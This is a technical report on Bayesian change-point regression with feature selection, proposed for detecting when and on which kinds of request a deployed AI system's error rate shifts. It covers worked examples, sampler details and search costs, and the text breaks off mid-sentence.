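# Bayesian change-point models with feature selection for finding when, and on which inputs, a deployed AI system's behaviour shifts

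## The monitoring problem and the ideas it needs

A Bayesian change-point model with feature selection is a statistical method for estimating when the process behind a series of records changed, and which measured properties mattered before and after. It splits the series into stretches at dates it estimates from the data. In each stretch it fits a separate equation that uses only a few of the available properties, and it assigns a probability to every candidate date and every property. Statisticians built it for data such as house prices. This report examines a proposal to use it on deployed AI systems, whose behaviour can change without notice and only for some kinds of request.

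Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 requests a day and gets 2% of them wrong. One request in twenty has a very long prompt. One Tuesday, after a routine server update, the error rate on long prompts rises from 2% to 6% and stays there, while the error rate on other requests doesn't change. Long prompts now produce 30 errors a day instead of 10. The daily total rises from 200 to 220, and the overall error rate from 2% to 2.2%.

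If errors occur independently, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 14, so an extra 20 errors could easily pass for ordinary variation. After ten such days, the surplus would be 200 errors against a standard deviation of about 44. Somebody would probably notice, but the total wouldn't show that prompt length was involved. Among long prompts alone, the standard deviation is only about 3 errors a day, so anyone looking at those prompts separately would see the jump on the Tuesday itself. Live services have had faults that affected only some requests, including incidents with Anthropic's Claude in 2025 and 2026. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that the average performance of clinical AI can likewise hide a decline in one group of patients.

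### What a request log holds

A request log is a table with one row per request, ordered by time. Each row has a time, some features and an outcome. A feature (statisticians say covariate) is a recorded property of the request, such as its length, its language or the client that sent it. The outcome is the behaviour the operator wants to watch, such as a refusal, a response judged to be wrong, or a score.

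OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for the records that software emits as it runs, gives a fair idea of the data available to a monitor. Its fields include the model the client requested, the model that responded (which may be a more specific version), the server's address, the reason the output stopped, the type of any error, and an identifier for the conversation. They also include counts of input and output tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Some of these fields describe outcomes. For example, the system produces the output tokens, so a monitor that uses their count as a feature may attribute a change in behaviour to that count and fail to report it.

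The standard makes recording the text of prompts and answers optional and warns that this text is likely to contain personal data. An operator who leaves it out cannot later work out a request's language or topic, and no statistical method can identify a feature missing from the log.

Logs record timeouts automatically, but someone has to measure the quality of answers. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback, which the operator reduces to a single score. Users can provide this feedback, but few do, and those who do are not a random sample. Complaints may rise simply because the system has different users.

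Automatic graders, usually other language models that read the request and the response, can score every row, but the grader can change too. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems, lists this among its long-term risks, since a provider may replace the model behind an endpoint without notice. In its tests, changes to the prompt or response format moved one grader's AUC (the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one) by roughly 0.04. The same prompt guidance made two other graders materially worse. A change-point model fed with such scores would detect the change in the grader and report it as a change in the deployed system, which is a good reason to record the grader's version in every row. *MOSS* stores the grader's identity with each run.

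The operator can also ask the system the same test questions at regular intervals, so a change in the answers cannot come from a change in what people ask. But an unchanged system can still answer the same question differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023 in which the same version, asked again, gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A monitor has to allow for that much noise before it reports a shift. Fixed questions also cover only what their writer thought to ask, so a test made of short prompts will not reveal a fault that occurs only on long ones.

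### Behaviour change and input shift

The overall error rate can move for two reasons. In a behaviour change, the system starts treating requests with the same features differently, for example long prompts. This alters p(*y* | *x*), the probability of each outcome *y* given the features *x*. In an input shift, the mix of requests changes while the system treats each kind as before, which alters only p(*x*), the distribution of the features. Dolin and colleagues use the standard names, concept drift for a behaviour change and covariate shift for an input shift.

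Suppose the system had always made errors on 10% of long prompts and 2% of short ones, and a new customer arrives who sends mostly long documents.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 180 errors in 9,000 (2%) | 120 errors in 6,000 (2%) |
| Long prompts | 100 errors in 1,000 (10%) | 400 errors in 4,000 (10%) |

The overall error rate nearly doubles, from 2.8% to 5.2%, even though the system has not changed, so an engineer looking for a faulty update will not find one. In the opening example, the system did break and the overall rate hardly moved. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the system has changed.

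These definitions depend on which features the log records. If the log records prompt length but not topic, and the long prompts change from novels to legal contracts, the error rate on long prompts may rise even though the system has not changed. Given the recorded features, this counts as a behaviour change, but it would count as an input shift if the log also recorded topic. A behaviour change and an input shift can also happen in the same week. Covariate-shift tests assume that p(*y* | *x*) has not changed, and Dolin and colleagues point out that this assumption usually cannot be verified without a separate test.

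Monitoring in practice focuses heavily on inputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Shifts in the features were among the properties monitored most often, while only two sources monitored concept drift, a change in the relation between features and outcome. Part of that gap comes from the review's categories, which count the quality of generated text separately. Still, the sources rarely monitor this relation directly, and changes in it are what the change-point model is designed to detect.

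### Regression, priors and Bayes factors

A regression is an equation that predicts the outcome from the features. Each feature has a coefficient, the amount by which the prediction moves when that feature goes up by one and the others stay fixed. For the opening example one feature is enough, equal to 1 for a long prompt and 0 otherwise:

predicted error rate = 0.02 + *b* × (long prompt)

*b* is 0 before the Tuesday, since length makes no difference, and 0.04 afterwards. The change point is the position in the log at which *b* changes. A segment is the stretch between two neighbouring change points, in which the coefficients stay constant.

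The operator doesn't know these values, so the method works with probabilities. A prior is the probability we assign to a claim before looking at the data. For example, if the system has changed in about one week in ten, the prior probability of a change this week is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. A posterior is the probability we assign to the same claim after looking at the data.

The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another, converts prior odds into posterior odds. If the log shows 6 errors in 100 long prompts, that result is about 14.5 times more probable if the true rate is 6% than if it is still 2%. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 14.5 gives posterior odds of about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%. With half the data, 3 errors in 50, the factor is only 3.8 and the posterior probability is 30%. *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular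 Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning*, by Li, Boyd and colleagues, uses the same rule in logarithms to decide, for each new batch of data, whether a change has occurred.

This example simplifies the problem by assuming that the new error rate would be 6% if anything had changed. In practice the new rate is unknown, so a real model averages over all the rates that its prior allows. If the prior put half its weight on 6% and half on 20%, the second half would contribute almost nothing because the data fit a 20% rate poorly. The Bayes factor would then drop to about 7 and the posterior to about 45%, even with the same data.

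Not knowing the date of a change also weakens the evidence for it. *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) computes a Bayes factor for a change at each past position in the series, then averages them, weighted by the prior for each position. If ten positions are equally likely and one has a factor of 50 while the others are near 1, the average is about 6. Not knowing which features are involved weakens the evidence in the same way, so a model that has to find both the date and the features needs more data than a test for one change specified in advance.

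### When, and on which inputs

The operator wants to know when the behaviour changed and on which inputs. Answering these questions one at a time can lead to errors, whichever comes first.

One approach is to find the date of the change first, then search for the affected inputs. Looking for the date in the overall error rate means averaging over every kind of request, which hid a tripling in the opening example. The search for affected inputs, usually called drift localisation, then depends on the estimated date. *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (2023) calls this dependence a major drawback, because localisation needs a "before" and an "after", so someone must detect the change first, which is itself hard. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) shows why the split matters. It treats localisation as a classification problem, in which an input counts as drifting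 if its content reveals which side of the split it came from.

Splitting the log at the wrong time weakens the signal. If the log covers twenty days and the fault starts after day 10, but the detector places it after day 5, the "after" group mixes five healthy days with ten faulty ones. Its error rate on long prompts is then 4.7% instead of 6%, so the measured increase over the healthy rate is a third smaller.

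Selecting features first, by fitting one regression to the whole log, can miss the ones that matter. If the fault affects only the last three days of thirty, long prompts have an error rate of 2.4% over the month, and their coefficient is 0.004 instead of 0.04. Most selection procedures would drop that feature. Effects of opposite sign before and after a change can cancel completely. In *Bayesian Inference for High Dimensional Changing Linear Regression*, Datta, Zou and Banerjee (2015) simulated data in which three features out of several hundred drive the outcome and all three coefficients change sign at the change point. If that point is halfway through the data, a single regression would estimate all three coefficients near zero, and the only features that matter would be discarded. Datta and colleagues warn that selection which ignores time can pick the wrong variables, so they estimate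 the change points and each segment's features together.

Keeping a separate chart for each group of requests is sensible for a handful of groups, and an operator who already suspects long prompts should chart them separately. With many groups, false alarms become frequent. Twenty yes-or-no features make 40 groups, and if each chart has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the operator can expect an average of two false alarms a week. Pairs of features, such as long prompts in Spanish, add 760 more groups. Higher thresholds reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real shifts. Features also overlap. If most long prompts come from one client, a single fault sets off both charts, and the engineer can't tell from them whether to look at the length or the client. A regression can estimate the effect of each feature while accounting for the other, although strongly correlated features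 are hard for any method to separate.

### What direct evidence exists

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have tested this model on the request logs of a deployed AI system. Several studies come close, but each lacks something important.

Datta and colleagues present a Bayesian change-point model with feature selection, but they tested it on simulations and 93 quarters of Minnesota house prices rather than on an AI system. *On Posterior consistency of Bayesian Changepoint models* (2021) sets out a theoretical framework for the same kind of model. In this framework, the analyst selects features by their posterior inclusion probability, which is the probability, given the data, that a feature has a non-zero coefficient in a particular segment.

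Yang and colleagues ran a Bayesian change-point regression on a week of Microsoft Azure traffic from live language models, recorded in 2024. They tracked the average number of tokens generated for coding requests in each five-minute interval and found three changes in six days. Their regression includes a trend and a daily cycle but no features of the requests, so it estimates when changes happened but not which requests they affected. The detected changes match visible shifts in the plotted series, but this is weak confirmation because the true dates are unknown. Token counts alone also cannot distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in inputs, because people who ask for longer programs get longer answers.

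Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe the closest competing method in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. They monitored an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, around the time of a model update whose date they knew. One version of their monitor uses yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model to estimate when a shift happened and which features shifted. It is not Bayesian and gives no probability for a date or a feature. It also looks for changes in the notes and the clinicians' edits themselves, whereas the regression model estimates how an outcome depends on features. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) is closer to the regression model in this respect, since it looks for features that predicted the outcome before a change and no longer do.

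Evidence for monitoring methods is usually thin. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live production. Judging the model therefore means combining several kinds of evidence. Proofs can establish that its answers approach the truth as data accumulate, provided its assumptions hold, and simulations can show how much data that takes. Experiments with deliberately introduced shifts use real text and have a known answer, but they usually test a different method. Records from live services show real faults, though the true date or cause is often missing.

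Much of this evidence depends on the assumption that requests are independent of each other. Yang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both assume this in their models, and every test that Dolin and colleagues tabulate requires it. Xie argues that deployed language models routinely violate the assumption, because users adapt to earlier answers and each turn of a conversation depends on the turns before it.

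## How the model finds times and features together

The model of Datta and colleagues is a linear regression whose coefficients may change at unknown moments. Take a log of *n* requests in order of time. Request *i* has an outcome *y*ᵢ and *p* features, collected in *x*ᵢ. The log has *K* change points, τ₁ < τ₂ < …, which cut it into *K* + 1 segments. For a request in segment *k*,

*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ′βₖ + εᵢ, with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

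Here βₖ holds the segment's *p* coefficients, and *x*ᵢ′βₖ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. The noise εᵢ is what the features leave unexplained. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance σ² that is the same in every segment.

### Priors for dates and features

The model places a uniform prior on the ordered positions of the *K* change points, so every set of *K* dates starts out equally probable. The day of a server update gets no more weight than any other day. An operator with a release calendar could change the prior to favour release days without altering the rest of the model.

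Each feature *j* also has an inclusion indicator *z*ₖⱼ in each segment, which equals 1 with prior probability *q*ₖ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient βₖⱼ has a normal prior centred on zero, which is narrow (variance σ²γ₀) if the indicator is 0 and wide (variance σ²γ₁) if it is 1. This is a spike-and-slab prior whose spike has some width, so an excluded feature has a coefficient near zero rather than exactly zero. Because each segment has its own indicators, a feature can be irrelevant before a change and important after it.

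The two widths come from Narisetty and He (2014), in *Bayesian variable selection with shrinking and diffusing priors*, who designed the prior for regressions without change points. They tie the widths to the number of observations. If the widths stayed fixed, they show, the method could miss a real coefficient about as large as the narrow prior's standard deviation, however much data arrived. For a segment of *n*ₖ requests whose outcomes have variance *s*², Datta and colleagues take over these defaults:

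γ₀ = *s*² / (10*n*ₖ)

γ₁ = *s*² × the larger of *p*²·¹ / (100*n*ₖ) and log *n*ₖ

With 2,000 requests in a segment, 20 features and both variances equal to 1, the narrow prior has a standard deviation of 0.007 and the wide prior has one of 2.8. The segment lengths in these formulas come from an initial guess at the change point.

The default *q*ₖ gives a 10% prior probability that more than ten features matter in a segment of ordinary size. With 500 features, *q*ₖ is about 0.014 and roughly seven features are expected to matter. With 20 features, a more likely number for a request log, *q*ₖ is about 0.38 and nearly eight are expected to matter. The default therefore only weakly favours simple explanations when there are few features, and an operator with a short list should probably set *q*ₖ lower.

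Narisetty and He derive a formula for the simplest case, where the features are uncorrelated and the noise variance is known. With the numbers above, their formula implies that a feature's estimated coefficient must be about 3.4 standard errors from zero before its inclusion probability passes one half. With 500 features, the threshold is about 4.5 standard errors.

### The joint posterior

Multiplying the likelihood by the priors gives the posterior, up to a constant:

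p(β, *z*, σ², τ | *y*, *X*) ∝ ∏ᵢ N(*y*ᵢ; *x*ᵢ′βₖ₍ᵢ₎, σ²) × ∏ₖ ∏ⱼ [N(βₖⱼ; 0, σ²γ(*z*ₖⱼ)) × Bern(*z*ₖⱼ; *q*ₖ)] × p(τ) × IG(σ²; *a*, *b*)

The left side contains the unknowns (all the coefficients β, all the indicators *z*, the noise variance σ² and the change points τ), given the outcomes *y* and the features *X*. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and ∏ means "multiply over".

The first product runs over requests. N(*y*ᵢ; *x*ᵢ′βₖ₍ᵢ₎, σ²) is the height of a normal curve at the observed outcome, so it is larger when the prediction is closer to that outcome. The subscript *k*(*i*) is the segment that request *i* falls in. The change points affect the likelihood only through *k*(*i*). Moving a change point changes which coefficients apply to the requests it passes over.

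The second product runs over every feature in every segment. For an included feature, γ(*z*ₖⱼ) is γ₁ and Bern(*z*ₖⱼ; *q*ₖ) is *q*ₖ, and for an excluded one they are γ₀ and 1 − *q*ₖ. The last two factors are the uniform prior on the dates and an inverse gamma distribution with settings *a* and *b*, which is a standard prior for a variance.

Dates and features share one formula, so uncertainty about one carries over to the other. If the change could have come on Tuesday or Thursday, the inclusion probabilities average over both days. There are usually too many combinations to sum directly. With one change point in 4,000 requests and 20 features, there are 3,999 possible positions and 2⁴⁰ patterns of inclusion, or about four quadrillion combinations.

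### The Gibbs sampler

Datta and colleagues therefore draw samples from the posterior. A Gibbs sampler draws one block of unknowns at a time from its distribution given the current values of all the others. After many passes, the share of draws in which a statement is true approximates its posterior probability.

The coefficients come first. For each segment the sampler draws

βₖ from N(*V*ₖ*X*ₖ′*Y*ₖ, σ²*V*ₖ), where *V*ₖ = (*X*ₖ′*X*ₖ + *D*ₖ⁻¹)⁻¹

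*X*ₖ and *Y*ₖ contain the segment's features and outcomes, and *D*ₖ is a diagonal matrix with γ₁ for each included feature and γ₀ for each excluded one. This is a regression with a penalty on large coefficients. In a segment of 2,000 requests with the settings above, the penalty shrinks the estimate for an excluded, uncorrelated feature to about an eleventh of its unpenalised value and barely changes the estimate for an included one.

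The sampler then draws the noise variance from an inverse gamma distribution. The shape parameter is *a* + *n*/2 + *p*(*K* + 1)/2. The scale parameter is *b* plus half the sum of squared prediction errors, plus half the sum of βₖ′*D*ₖ⁻¹βₖ over the segments. The variance therefore tends to be larger when the current coefficients predict poorly.

The sampler then draws each indicator. The probability that *z*ₖⱼ = 1 is

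*q*ₖN(βₖⱼ; 0, σ²γ₁) / [*q*ₖN(βₖⱼ; 0, σ²γ₁) + (1 − *q*ₖ)N(βₖⱼ; 0, σ²γ₀)]

This step compares how well the two priors explain the coefficient just drawn. A value near zero fits the narrow prior better, so the feature probably drops out for the next pass.

Anyone implementing the model should check the noise-variance and indicator draws, because the formulas that Datta and colleagues print for them omit terms that Narisetty and He include. The noise-variance formula leaves out the coefficient terms. The indicator formula leaves out the factor 1/√γ, which makes a wide normal curve lower than a narrow one. With the settings above, omitting this factor would multiply the odds of inclusion by about 390.

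The sampler updates the change points last. Their distribution has no standard form, so Datta and colleagues use a Metropolis step, which proposes a small random shift of the change points and accepts or rejects it. If the outcomes are *r* times as probable after the shift, the sampler accepts it with probability *r*, or always if *r* is above 1. Only the requests between the old and new positions affect *r*, because all the others keep the same coefficients.

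Their proposals have a variance of 0.1, so a typical shift is about a third of one position. That suited series of 200 observations, but on a log of 4,000 requests, a random walk with such steps would need around ten million passes to drift 1,000 positions. *A generalized Bayesian approach to multiple changepoint analysis* (Wang, Thomas and Jauch, 2026) avoids the problem by computing the probability of every position between the two neighbouring change points and drawing the new position from those probabilities. Its likelihood differs from the one used here, but the same draw works.

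A sampler of this kind can still get stuck at one locally good set of features. *Fast Bayesian High-Dimensional Gaussian Graphical Model Estimation* (2023), which uses the same prior, notes that drawing indicators given the current coefficients is fast but raises this risk. The dates can get stuck too, since coefficients fitted to the current segments favour the current boundaries. Datta and colleagues ran several chains of 100,000 passes each from different starting values and discarded the first half of each. If the chains disagree, the operator shouldn't trust the probabilities from any of them.

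### The one-half rule

The average of *z*ₖⱼ over the retained draws is the feature's posterior inclusion probability in that segment. Datta and colleagues keep a feature if this probability exceeds one half. Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, call the resulting set the median probability model. They prove that, under fairly severe conditions, it predicts future outcomes better on average than any other single set, including the most probable one. The main result requires uncorrelated features. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) shows that with correlated features the rule may not be optimal, because the best choice can depend on how often features appear together.

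Suppose most long prompts come from one client, and the sampler includes length in 48% of draws and the client in another 48%, never both. The rule drops both features, although the probability that one of them matters is 96%. An operator tracing a fault should therefore check how often each combination of features appears in the draws before concluding that nothing is wrong. Narisetty and He also cite an argument that the rule keeps too few features in small samples. As an alternative, they suggest ranking the features by inclusion probability, then using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra coefficients, to choose how many to keep.

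### Choosing the number of change points

So far *K* has been fixed, but an operator rarely knows how often the system changed. One can instead give *K* a prior and sample it too. Each additional change point adds a segment with *p* coefficients, so the sampler must move between spaces of different dimension. Reversible jump sampling does this by proposing to add or remove a segment together with its coefficients. Datta and colleagues warn that simple versions reject most of these proposals because randomly proposed coefficients seldom fit, especially when there are many features.

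They prefer to fit the model separately for each *K* and compare scores on the deviance information criterion, or DIC. The deviance is −2 times the log-likelihood, and

DIC = average deviance over the draws + *p*_D

where *p*_D, the effective number of parameters, is that average minus the deviance at the average parameter values. The lowest DIC wins. The penalty can misbehave when a change point has two plausible positions, because their average may be a position that fits badly. A DIC comparison also gives no probability that the system changed at all. Any inclusion probability computed after it is conditional on the chosen *K*.

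*BridgeChange*, an R package for change-point regression with many features, uses a similar score called WAIC to choose the number of change points. Its demonstration uses 100 simulated observations, 50 features and one change point halfway through. The scores for zero, one and two change points are 242.6, 31.3 and 56.2, so the package picks one change point, which has the lowest score. Wang and colleagues instead deliberately fit too many change points, then check which ones separate distinguishable data.

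Other methods do give *K*, the number of changes, a posterior without jumping between dimensions. *On Posterior consistency of Bayesian Changepoint models* attaches a yes-or-no change indicator to every position, so *K* is the number of indicators that equal 1. The model's spike is exactly zero. However, the equations as written give each feature a single inclusion indicator for the whole series, so a feature's effect can change size between segments but cannot appear or vanish.

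When the coefficients of a segment can be averaged out exactly, the sampler only has to draw the change-point dates. *Change-point Detection and Segmentation of Discrete Data using Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) does this for sequences of symbols, proposing at each step to delete a random change point or add one. Solari's *Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Segmentation* (2026) uses no sampling. It scores every possible segment once and then sums over all ways of joining segments, which gives exact probabilities for *K* and for each date. Memory use grows with the square of the series length and reached 500 MB at 2,048 observations, so a day of 10,000 requests would take about 12 GB unless the operator grouped them. Each of Solari's standard segments has a single rate or mean, with no feature selection.

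### Yes/no outcomes

A refusal or an error is a yes-or-no outcome, which linear regression fits poorly. Its predictions can fall below 0 or above 1, and the noise variance is not constant because an outcome with probability *r* has variance *r*(1 − *r*). Datta and colleagues leave such outcomes to future work, but the components needed to model them already exist.

*Inferring Change Points in High-Dimensional Regression via Approximate Message Passing* (2024) writes out logistic regression with change points, in which

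P(*y*ᵢ = 1) = exp(*x*ᵢ′βₖ) / (1 + exp(*x*ᵢ′βₖ))

The coefficients now act on the log odds, the logarithm of the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. An error rate of 5% has log odds of −2.94, and a rate of 15% has log odds of −1.73. If the error rate rises from 5% to 15% on long prompts but stays at 5% on short ones, the coefficient on length rises from 0 to 1.21.

The normal draw for the coefficients no longer works, because this likelihood is not a normal curve in βₖ. Polson, Scott and Windle (2012), in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables*, restore it by adding one artificial unknown, ωᵢ, for each request. Writing ψᵢ for the log odds *x*ᵢ′βₖ, they prove that

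exp(*y*ᵢψᵢ) / (1 + exp(ψᵢ)) = ½ exp((*y*ᵢ − ½)ψᵢ) × ∫ exp(−ωψᵢ²/2) p(ω) dω

where p(ω) is the density of a Pólya-Gamma distribution, PG(1, 0), an infinite weighted sum of gamma variables. For a fixed ω, the right-hand side is the exponential of a quadratic in ψᵢ, and that is the shape of a normal curve. The sampler then alternates two draws:

ωᵢ from PG(1, *x*ᵢ′βₖ)

βₖ from N(*V*ₖ*X*ₖ′κₖ, *V*ₖ), where *V*ₖ = (*X*ₖ′ΩₖXₖ + *D*ₖ⁻¹)⁻¹

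The vector κₖ contains *y*ᵢ − ½ for each request in the segment, and Ωₖ is a diagonal matrix of the ωᵢ, which act as weights. A request's average weight is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.15 at a 5% error rate. The method is exact, and its routine for drawing ω accepts more than 99.9% of proposals.

With this in the change-point model, the sampler draws ω instead of the noise variance. The indicators work as before, with σ² set to 1. The change-point step uses the logistic likelihood directly, and the sampler redraws every ωᵢ immediately afterwards. The default prior widths need reconsidering because they depend on the variance of the outcomes, and the coefficients are now in log odds. An intercept should always stay in the model with an ordinary wide prior, or the narrow prior will pull a 5% error rate towards 50%.

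Wang and colleagues also combine change points with Pólya-Gamma draws, but their regression predicts which segment a row belongs to. It therefore reacts to any difference between segments, including a change in the mix of requests.

### Other priors for the coefficients

Given the change points, the posterior splits into separate regressions, so an analyst can change the prior on the coefficients without changing the rest of the model. The Bayesian lasso gives every coefficient the same Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and moderately heavy tails. This prior doesn't separate features that matter from those that don't, so it produces no inclusion probabilities. Datta and colleagues instead select a feature when the interval for its coefficient excludes zero.

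The Bayesian group lasso ties a feature's coefficients together across segments. It assumes that the same features matter before and after a change and only the strength of their effects differs. That assumption is wrong for the server fault, because prompt length has no effect until the update.

The horseshoe is a prior for cases where a few coefficients are large and the rest are almost zero. Each coefficient has a normal prior whose standard deviation is a shared scale times an individual scale. Both scales have half-Cauchy priors, which have very heavy tails. The shared scale pulls all the coefficients towards zero, and the individual scales let large ones stay large. Wang and colleagues use the horseshoe when they expect changes in only a few of many dimensions. It has no inclusion indicators either.

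Selection can also work on blocks of coefficients. *A generalized Bayesian method for identifying local and global changepoints* (2026), a paper on networks, gives each node one spike-and-slab indicator per segment. Switching the indicator off sets every coefficient involving that node to zero. A request log has similar blocks, such as the columns that record a request's language.

### A worked example

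With a single yes-or-no feature, you can do the calculation by hand. Suppose there are 4,000 requests, and 20% of them have long prompts. The error rate is 5%, except on long prompts after request 2,000, where it rises to 15%.

| | Requests 1–2,000 | Requests 2,001–4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompts | 20 errors in 400 | 60 errors in 400 |
| Short prompts | 80 errors in 1,600 | 80 errors in 1,600 |
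| All requests | 100 errors in 2,000 | 140 errors in 2,000 |

Give each segment its own unknown error rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally probable beforehand. Solari gives the beta-binomial formula for the probability of the data averaged over that prior, called the marginal likelihood. For *y* errors in *m* requests it reduces to

*A*(*y*, *m*) = *y*! (*m* − *y*)! / (*m* + 1)!

One error in two requests, for example, gives 1/6. The Bayes factor for a change at request 2,000 is the product of the two segments' marginal likelihoods divided by the marginal likelihood of the whole log with one rate. In natural logarithms,

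all requests: log *A*(100, 2000) + log *A*(140, 2000) − log *A*(240, 4000) = −912.96 + 912.54 = −0.4

long prompts: log *A*(20, 400) + log *A*(60, 400) − log *A*(80, 800) = −255.20 + 263.69 = 8.5

The Bayes factor for a change in the overall rate is 0.65, which slightly favours no change. For long prompts alone, it is about 4,900 in favour of a change. For short prompts, the same calculation gives odds of about 52 to 1 against a change.

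The overall result depends on the prior. A conventional test of 5% against 7% gives a *p*-value of about 0.008, which most analysts would call significant. The Bayes factor is weaker because the flat prior puts weight on rates such as 40% or 90%, and a model with two rates is penalised twice for this. With a Beta(1, 19) prior, which is centred on 5%, the overall Bayes factor becomes about 4 and the log Bayes factor for long prompts about 9.5. The evidence on long prompts is strong under either prior.

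The joint model compares dates and features at once. "Length matters" means that long and short prompts have separate error rates in a segment. Each log marginal likelihood below is relative to the simplest case, where there is no change and length has no effect.

| Explanation | Relative log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|
| No change, length never matters | 0 |
| No change, length matters throughout | 9.0 |
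| Change at 2,000, length never matters | −0.4 |
| Change at 2,000, length matters only before | −3.9 |
| Change at 2,000, length matters only after | 17.0 |
| Change at 2,000, length matters before and after | 13.5 |

If all six explanations are equally probable beforehand, the true one gets a posterior probability of 97%. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to the explanation in the last row, so the inclusion probability of length is about 3% before the change and almost 100% after it. A regression that included length but not time would also show that length matters, but it would estimate the error rate on long prompts at 10%, which was not the rate in either half.

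### What searching costs

These figures assume that someone chose request 2,000 and prompt length in advance. If the position of the change is unknown, the Bayes factor has to be averaged over all 3,999 possible positions. Positions near the true one fit the data nearly as well. If the errors fall evenly within each half, the positions around the true one together contribute as much as about 190 positions with the full Bayes factor of 4,900. The average is then about 230, compared with 1.2 if only the true position fitted the data.

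Searching through more features also raises the risk of chance findings. In *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, Scott and Berger (2010) point out that a Bayes factor between two fixed models doesn't correct for this, because it stays the same however many other features the analyst tries. The correction has to come from the prior, and setting every inclusion probability to one half provides none. If the inclusion probability is instead treated as unknown, with a uniform prior, the model with one particular feature has 1/30 the prior probability of the model with no features when there are 30 candidates, and 1/60 when there are 60.

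They tested this with ten real features and up to 90 irrelevant ones. With 90 irrelevant features, a prior inclusion probability of one half produced ten false positives, while the uniform prior produced none. However, the uniform prior also made one real feature of middling strength harder to detect. Its posterior inclusion probability fell from 91% to 34% as the number of irrelevant features increased from 1 to 90.

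Applied to the 4,000 requests, with the earlier prior odds of 1 to 9 that anything changed and an equal share of that probability for each candidate, the search has roughly this effect:

| What is unknown | Bayes factor after the search | Posterior odds of a change in long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,900 | 545 to 1 |
| The date | 230 | 26 to 1 |
| The date, and which of 20 features | 12 | 1.3 to 1 |
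| The date, and which of 800 groups | 0.3 | 1 to 31 |

The 800 groups come from taking 20 yes-or-no features singly and in pairs. A tripled error rate on a fifth of the traffic is overwhelming evidence to someone who already suspected long prompts, but it is almost no evidence in a search that starts with no particular suspicion.

More data quickly solves this problem. With 8,000 requests and the same error rates, the log Bayes factor on long prompts rises from 8.5 to 19.7, while the logarithm of the number of positions rises by only 0.7. Even the search over 800 groups then gives odds of about 1,200 to 1. Several changes are harder to find than one, because there are about eight million possible pairs of positions for two change points in 4,000 requests.

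### The independence assumptions

All these probabilities depend on the following assumptions, which the equations make by multiplying terms together or by leaving a connection out.

1. Outcomes are independent of each other, given the features, the coefficients and the change points. An error on one request says nothing more about the next. If a client automatically resent every request and got the same result, the log would hold 8,000 rows, and the log Bayes factor would rise from 8.5 to 19.7 without any new information.
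2. The size of the noise is independent of the features and of time. The linear model has a single σ² for all requests in all segments. The logistic version drops this assumption, because there the error rate fixes the variance.
3. The features are independent of earlier outcomes. The model takes *X* as given, so a user who rephrases a prompt after a bad answer falls outside it.
4. Whether a request has a recorded outcome is independent of what that outcome was, given the features. The likelihood includes only the rows with a score or a label.
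5. Coefficients are independent across features beforehand, given the indicators and the noise variance. The prior has no way to express that two features are likely to have similar effects.
6. Inclusion indicators are independent across features. Learning that length matters does not change the prior probability that the client matters too.
7. Coefficients and indicators are independent across segments. After each change point the model starts afresh, so it cannot carry over what it learned about features that did not change, or recognise a return to earlier behaviour after a rollback.
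8. Change points are independent of each other beforehand, apart from their order. A first change makes a second one soon afterwards neither more nor less likely.
9. Change points are independent of the features and of the coefficients beforehand. Neither a new model version in the log nor a sudden change in the mix of requests makes a change at that moment more probable, and the size of a change has no connection with its date.

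## Three meanings of "which inputs changed"

An engineer who asks which inputs changed may want to know any of three things.

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Which features matter within a segment? | Each feature's inclusion probability in that segment |
| Which features have a different effect after the change? | The difference between a feature's coefficients in neighbouring segments |
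| Which features became more or less common? | The distribution of the features before and after |

The model of Datta and colleagues produces inclusion probabilities, but treating any difference between the features selected in each segment as a change can produce false positives and miss real changes.

### Features that matter and effects that change

Suppose an operator splits a log at two server releases, neither of which affected the error rate. The system makes errors on 15% of long prompts and 5% of short ones throughout. The last segment has only 100 requests because the second release went out 15 minutes ago.

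| Requests | Long prompts | Short prompts | Probability that length matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2,000 | 60 errors in 400 | 80 errors in 1,600 | almost 100% |
| 2,001–4,000 | 60 errors in 400 | 80 errors in 1,600 | almost 100% |
| 4,001–4,100 | 3 errors in 20 | 4 errors in 80 | 35% |

These probabilities come from the same beta-binomial formula as the worked example, starting from even odds. Under the one-half rule, length is selected in the first two segments but not the third. Length has the same effect in all three, but the third segment's 20 long prompts are too few to show it. An engineer comparing the lists might wrongly conclude that the second release had fixed the system's behaviour on long prompts.

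Comparing the two lists can also miss a real change. In the simulation by Datta and colleagues where every coefficient changes sign, the same three features matter before and after, so the lists would match.

It is better to look at the difference between the coefficients directly. The sampler already provides what is needed:

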